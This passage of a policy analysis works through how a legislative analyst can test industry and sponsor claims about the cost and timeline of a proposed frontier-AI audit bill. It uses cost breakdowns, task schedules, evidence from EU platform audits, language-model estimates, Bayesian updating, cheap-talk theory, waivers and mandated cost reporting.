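The analyst next asks the association for each term in the cost identity. The association replies that a developer will release five models a year, that each will need an audit, and that developers do none of this work today. It puts the cost of one audit at $10 million: $6 million for the auditor, $3 million for the developer's own staff and $1 million for a secure place to work. Five audits would therefore cost $50 million a year.

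The bill requires only one audit a year, so at the association's own cost per audit, the annual total would be $10 million. If developers already did a fifth of the work, the added cost would be $8 million. However, the bill does not specify whether an audit stays valid after a company releases a new model. If the regulator also required a $5 million review after each of four later releases, the total would be $30 million, or $24 million if developers already did a fifth of that work. Legislators could settle most of the disagreement by adding one sentence about later releases.

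The sponsor's $1 million figure covers the fee for a small team of auditors but not the developer's staff. If either side refuses to break down its figure, the figure may still be right, but the analyst has no reason to give it much weight.

For the deadline, the analyst asks for the tasks in order, with how long each takes and who controls it.

| Task | Months | Who controls it | What has to come first |
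|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on audit criteria | 9 | state agency | nothing |
| Choose an auditor and sign a contract | 3 | developer | nothing |
| Recruit and vet the audit team | 9 | auditor | contract |
| Set up secure access to models and records | 6 | developer | contract |
| Carry out the audit | 6 | auditor and developer | everything above |
| Correct errors and issue the report | 3 | auditor and developer | audit |

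The durations add up to 36 months, which is how the association got three years. But several tasks can run at the same time. If the developer signs a contract in month 3, the audit team, the criteria and the secure access are all ready by month 12. The audit ends in month 18 and the report comes out in month 21, so the association's estimate is too long and the sponsor's 18 months is too short.

The answer depends on when the state agency issues its criteria. If they came 18 months late, about as late as the first European standard for high-risk AI, the report would not appear until month 36. The association's forecast would then be correct, but because of a delay that developers could not control.

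### What companies already do

The association's claim that developers do none of this work is easy to check against published reviews and agreements. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports or monitoring between October 2025 and May 2026. OpenAI has agreed to give four outside groups access to source code, training data and its researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In September 2026 six companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, promised at the White House to use an outside auditor or evaluator. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the promise has no legal force and sets no detailed standards for the tests.

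An analyst can also overestimate how much of a requirement companies already meet. The companies agreed to these reviews one subject at a time, while the invented bill covers a developer's whole framework. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the choice to them. The low scores from Stelling and colleagues suggest that the frameworks themselves may also involve less work than they appear to.

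Companies may be doing some of this work only because they expect regulation. OpenAI says its agreements support its White House commitments, and ITPro attributes them to political pressure. As with SB 53, the law's cost includes any work that a developer would later have dropped without the law.

A similar rule elsewhere is a good check on the three years. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor every year. The detailed audit rules, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), date from 20 October 2023. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) reports that 19 providers had published their first audit reports by the end of 2024. The EU first designated these services in 2023, according to the accounting firm KPMG (2025), so the providers took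 less than two years even counting from designation.

Those audits were fast partly because they were shallow. The DSA Observatory found that auditors seemed reluctant to interpret the law or assess the platforms' wider risks to society. A thorough audit of an AI developer would also need specialists in areas such as biological weapons, who are harder to hire than accountants. The European experience shows that large technology companies can obtain an audit in well under three years, but it is weaker evidence of how soon they could obtain a thorough one.

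The analyst should also read what the same companies tell investors. American securities law punishes companies for misleading investors about facts that matter to the share price, but companies rarely face consequences for exaggerating a bill's cost in testimony. A developer has misled one of the two audiences if it tells legislators that audits would cripple it and tells investors that compliance costs will be minor.

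If a company doesn't mention the cost in its financial report, that is weaker evidence. A cost of $50 million would be 10% of revenue for a developer at the bill's threshold, but only 0.1% for a company with revenue of $50 billion, which might not mention it even if the estimate were right. Companies also tend to list every risk they can think of in these reports without saying how likely each one is, and a privately held developer may not publish a report at all.

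### Suppliers, pilots and technical reviews

An analyst can ask several audit firms to price the same written specification and say when they could start. Until they reply, the analyst can make a rough comparison with the budgets of existing organisations. AVERI, an institute that promotes AI audits, wanted $13 million to pay for 14 staff and two years of operations, according to Fortune (2026). That is about $464,000 per person per year. At that rate, $50 million would pay for roughly 108 people for a year, and the sponsor's $1 million would pay for two. METR (2025) said each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in all.

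METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies have given it free access to their models. A commercial auditor would charge more than these budgets, to cover profit, insurance and the cost of being sued. Some inputs are also expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), an evaluator said that testing a model's hacking skills responsibly would require buying information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

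Suppliers also have interests. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises a "giant loophole" in the White House agreement, and her company sells the accredited AI assurance services she discusses. A firm like hers might quote a low price to help a bill pass and raise it once developers have to buy, so an offer that binds the firm for the first year is better evidence than an estimate.

A pilot can measure the work directly. Two developers might let an auditor check one part of their frameworks, such as protection against model theft, while everyone records their hours. But volunteers are probably better prepared than other companies, and multiplying the pilot's hours can overstate the work in a full audit. If setting up access takes 400 hours and checking each part takes another 200, a pilot on one part takes 600 hours. Multiplying by ten gives 6,000 hours for ten parts, but a real audit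 would take 2,400 because access is set up only once.

The remaining check is a review by independent experts. NetChoice suggested that Illinois commission a study of whether the necessary standards and evaluators existed, and that audits become compulsory only after the study was finished and any missing standards and evaluators were in place. The study is a sensible idea, but making the start date depend on it is riskier, because the audit requirement might never take effect if the study ran late or nobody developed the standards. Legislators could instead set a deadline for the study and a start date for audits that applies unless they vote to change it.

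Independent experts may still get most of their data from the companies, as the National Academy of Sciences did when it studied car exhausts. Their findings can also go out of date quickly. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

### Compliance hours estimated by language models

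A cheaper method is to ask an AI model how much work a law would take. For *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours their companies would need to comply. One California rule requires businesses to assess the privacy risks of how they use personal data. Officials expected this to take 120 hours in the first year, while Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580.

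Rinehart concluded that the models' cost estimates were consistently higher than the official ones, but ChatGPT's first-year range of 90 to 250 hours includes the official figure. For later years, all the models estimated more hours than officials did.

Rinehart's results for a proposed federal reporting rule depend on how many companies it would cover. Officials had estimated a total of 5,000 hours for at most 15 companies, and he divided by 15 to get 333 hours each. Claude's estimate of 1,140 hours per company is more than three times that. If the rule covered only five companies, the official estimate would be 1,000 hours each, and Claude's would be 14% higher.

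Even if all the models had agreed, they would not have measured anything. They learned from much of the same text, so they may share the same mistakes. If each estimate contains a shared error with variance s² and a separate error with variance v, and the separate errors are unrelated, the average of n models has an error variance of:

s² + v / n

Adding models shrinks only the second term. Suppose both errors are typically about 100 hours. One model would then be off by about 141 hours and four models together by about 112, and adding more models could not bring the error below 100. Close agreement between models shows that v is small, but s could still be large.

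The official figure of 120 hours was also a forecast, based on conversations with people in the industry. Official forecasts of paperwork can be badly wrong. Rinehart cites a GAO review that found one forecast as much as $270 million too low and another more than 12 million hours too high. To find out whether language models do better, researchers would have to test them on rules whose actual costs became known only after the models' training data ended, because otherwise the data might include the answers.

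In a second experiment, on a California bill about automated decisions, the models' estimates differed on every term in the cost identity. *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that the number of types of affected business ranged from 19 to 92, and hourly wages from about $65 to $250. Ten-year costs per company ranged from $620,000 to $8.3 million, although the lowest figure was for a company using an automated decision system and the highest was for one developing it.

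An analyst should also check arithmetic done by people. Rinehart quotes official costs for the privacy rule of $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year. Over ten years these add up to between $486 million and $765 million before discounting, but he gives a discounted total of $4 billion to $7 billion.

Language models are more useful for drafting the list of tasks that an analyst sends to companies. For the audit bill, a model's draft might include security vetting for auditors, and the analyst could then ask audit firms how long that takes.

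### How much a warning should change a belief

Suppose legislators move the audit deadline to 24 months, and the industry still calls it infeasible. Before hearing this, the analyst had put the chance that it was infeasible at 20%. What matters now is how much more often companies give such warnings when they are true. If companies call a rule infeasible in 95% of cases where it is and in 80% of cases where it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2. The analyst multiplies the prior odds by this ratio:

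(0.20 / 0.80) × 1.19 ≈ 0.30

Odds of 0.30 correspond to a probability of about 23%. The warning is slightly informative, but it should barely change anyone's mind. Other evidence could change it much more. The percentages in this table are invented too:

| Evidence | How often if infeasible | How often if feasible | Likelihood ratio | A 20% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The industry calls the rule infeasible | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 23% |
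| The industry does not call it infeasible | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 6% |
| Every qualified auditor declines the work in writing | 60% | 10% | 6 | 60% |
| A developer completes the required audit in a pilot | 5% | 50% | 0.1 | 2% |

The real rates are unknown, but a ratio near one is plausible. In the Office of Technology Assessment's review, firms complied with five of the six workplace rules that industry had called unworkable.

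Repeating a claim adds little evidence. A letter signed by ten associations is still one piece of evidence. Treating the signatures as ten independent warnings would multiply the odds by 1.19 ten times and raise the probability from 20% to about 58%.

When companies usually object to new rules, a decision not to object can be more informative than an objection. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reports that Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the technology lobby in opposing the Illinois law. This is evidence that they expected to manage the audits, though they may also have hoped the law would burden competitors more.

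### Cheap talk and contracts that reveal costs

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot verify it. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can convey some information, but less as the speaker's interests diverge from the listener's.

Suppose an audit is equally likely to cost anything from nothing to $50 million. Only the developer knows the cost, and it always wants legislators to act as if the cost were $5 million higher than it is. Legislators can't trust an exact figure, because the developer would inflate it. At most, they can learn whether the cost is above or below $15 million. If they hear "below", they assume the average of that range, $7.5 million. If they hear "above", they assume $32.5 million.

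A developer whose true cost is $15 million wants legislators to assume $20 million, which is equally far from both averages, so it gains nothing by switching messages. Developers with lower costs prefer to say "below", and those with higher costs prefer to say "above". If developers wanted to inflate the cost by $12.5 million or more, legislators would learn nothing even from this rough message. Asking for the number of audits and the unit cost helps because an analyst can verify some of those figures, unlike cheap talk.

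The state can also make companies choose between contracts that suit different costs. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole developed the theory of such contracts in the 1980s. Suppose the state hires the auditors itself and recovers the money from developers. It doesn't know whether an audit costs the audit firm $6 million or $12 million, so it offers a choice between a fixed price of $7 million and repayment of the firm's documented costs plus $500,000. A firm with costs of $6 million would earn $1 million from the fixed price but only $500,000 from repayment, so it takes the fixed price. A firm with costs of $12 million would lose $5 million on the fixed price, so it chooses repayment.

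Each firm reveals its costs by its choice. To get this information, the state pays the cheaper firm $500,000 more than it would have under repayment. But a firm on a fixed price can raise its profit by doing a worse audit, so the state has to be able to judge the quality of the work.

### Waivers and staged deadlines

Legislators can keep a deadline and still offer a waiver to any company that cannot meet it. The company should have to prove that it cannot, as the carmakers had to in International Harvester, because it holds the records. Under the audit bill, a developer seeking six more months might have to show when it first approached auditors, what they offered and why each offer failed.

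Waivers can reward companies that prepared late. To discourage late preparation, the state could charge $500,000 for each extra month and require a limited audit in the meantime. A developer that could meet the deadline by spending another $1 million would not pay $3 million for a six-month extension, but one that would have to spend $20 million probably would. The fee therefore tests the developer's claim and limits the advantage of delay, although a very rich company might pay it just to avoid the trouble of meeting the deadline.

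Small companies with a valid case for relief may struggle to prove it. If an application takes 300 hours at $200 an hour, the $60,000 cost is trivial for a developer above the bill's revenue threshold but heavy for a startup covered by a broader law. When companies can't comply on time because a public standard is missing, the regulator could extend the date for all of them without requiring individual applications.

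Applications may also contain secrets, such as weaknesses in a developer's security. The regulator can keep those details confidential and publish why it granted each waiver and how long the waiver lasts. Audit laws already make similar compromises. Illinois requires developers to publish only a "high-level summary" of the audit report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The European platform law allows versions of audit reports that leave out confidential information, according to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. But if the regulator withholds too much, outsiders can't tell whether the company proved its case.

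Staged deadlines test a timing claim one part at a time. The audit bill could require a signed contract with an auditor by month 6, a security audit by month 15 and a full audit by month 24. If most developers could not find an auditor by month 6, legislators would learn about the shortage 18 months before the final deadline. They would also learn whether auditors were refusing work for fear of lawsuits, a problem that Brundage and colleagues expect to be worst for the highest-risk systems.

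Illinois used a simpler version of this idea by giving everyone more time. According to CNHI, amendments moved the audit deadline from 2027 to 2028 and clarified who could do the audits. TechNet, another trade association, still objected that there were no national standards.

Each stage of a phased rule adds paperwork, and the public waits longer for full protection. Companies may also drag out an early stage if they expect legislators to respond by postponing the later ones. Setting fixed dates and granting waivers case by case weakens that incentive, because a developer that was slow on purpose would have trouble proving that it had tried to meet the deadline. Legislators could also start with the largest developers, but those developers' costs would be a poor guide to what smaller ones would pay.

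### Cost reports agreed in advance

A law can also require developers to report the figures needed to settle the argument about cost. Before the audit bill takes effect, developers would complete a form showing what they already spend on outside reviews and how much they expect the law to add. The form would have separate lines for auditors' fees, staff hours and secure access, and developers would complete it again after the first and third years.

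The form has to be set first because otherwise each side can choose the definition of cost that suits it. Harrington and Morgenstern quote earlier advice that an analysis can more credibly claim to be impartial if officials set out its template before the parties produce their own studies. They also describe a US Census Bureau survey that asked companies about their spending on pollution control from 1982 to 1994, but in a form that let nobody link the answers to particular rules.

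The Digital Services Act requires the European Commission to report publicly each year on the supervisory fees it charges platforms. A similar report for AI audits would also need to include the companies' own spending.

Reporting costs is a burden, so under a law that covers thousands of firms, the regulator could survey a sample and leave out the smallest. If a law covers only a few developers, publishing an average would not keep their figures private. For example, if three developers report and the regulator publishes the total, each can subtract its own spending and learn what the other two spent together. Publishing ranges, such as $5 million to $10 million, would protect the companies and still be precise enough to test a claim of $50 million.

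Developers would also have reasons to misreport. A developer that had forecast $50 million might count ordinary security work as an audit cost, and one that supported the bill might leave out staff time. The regulator could check audit fees against auditors' invoices, but staff hours are harder to verify unless developers start recording them before the law applies.
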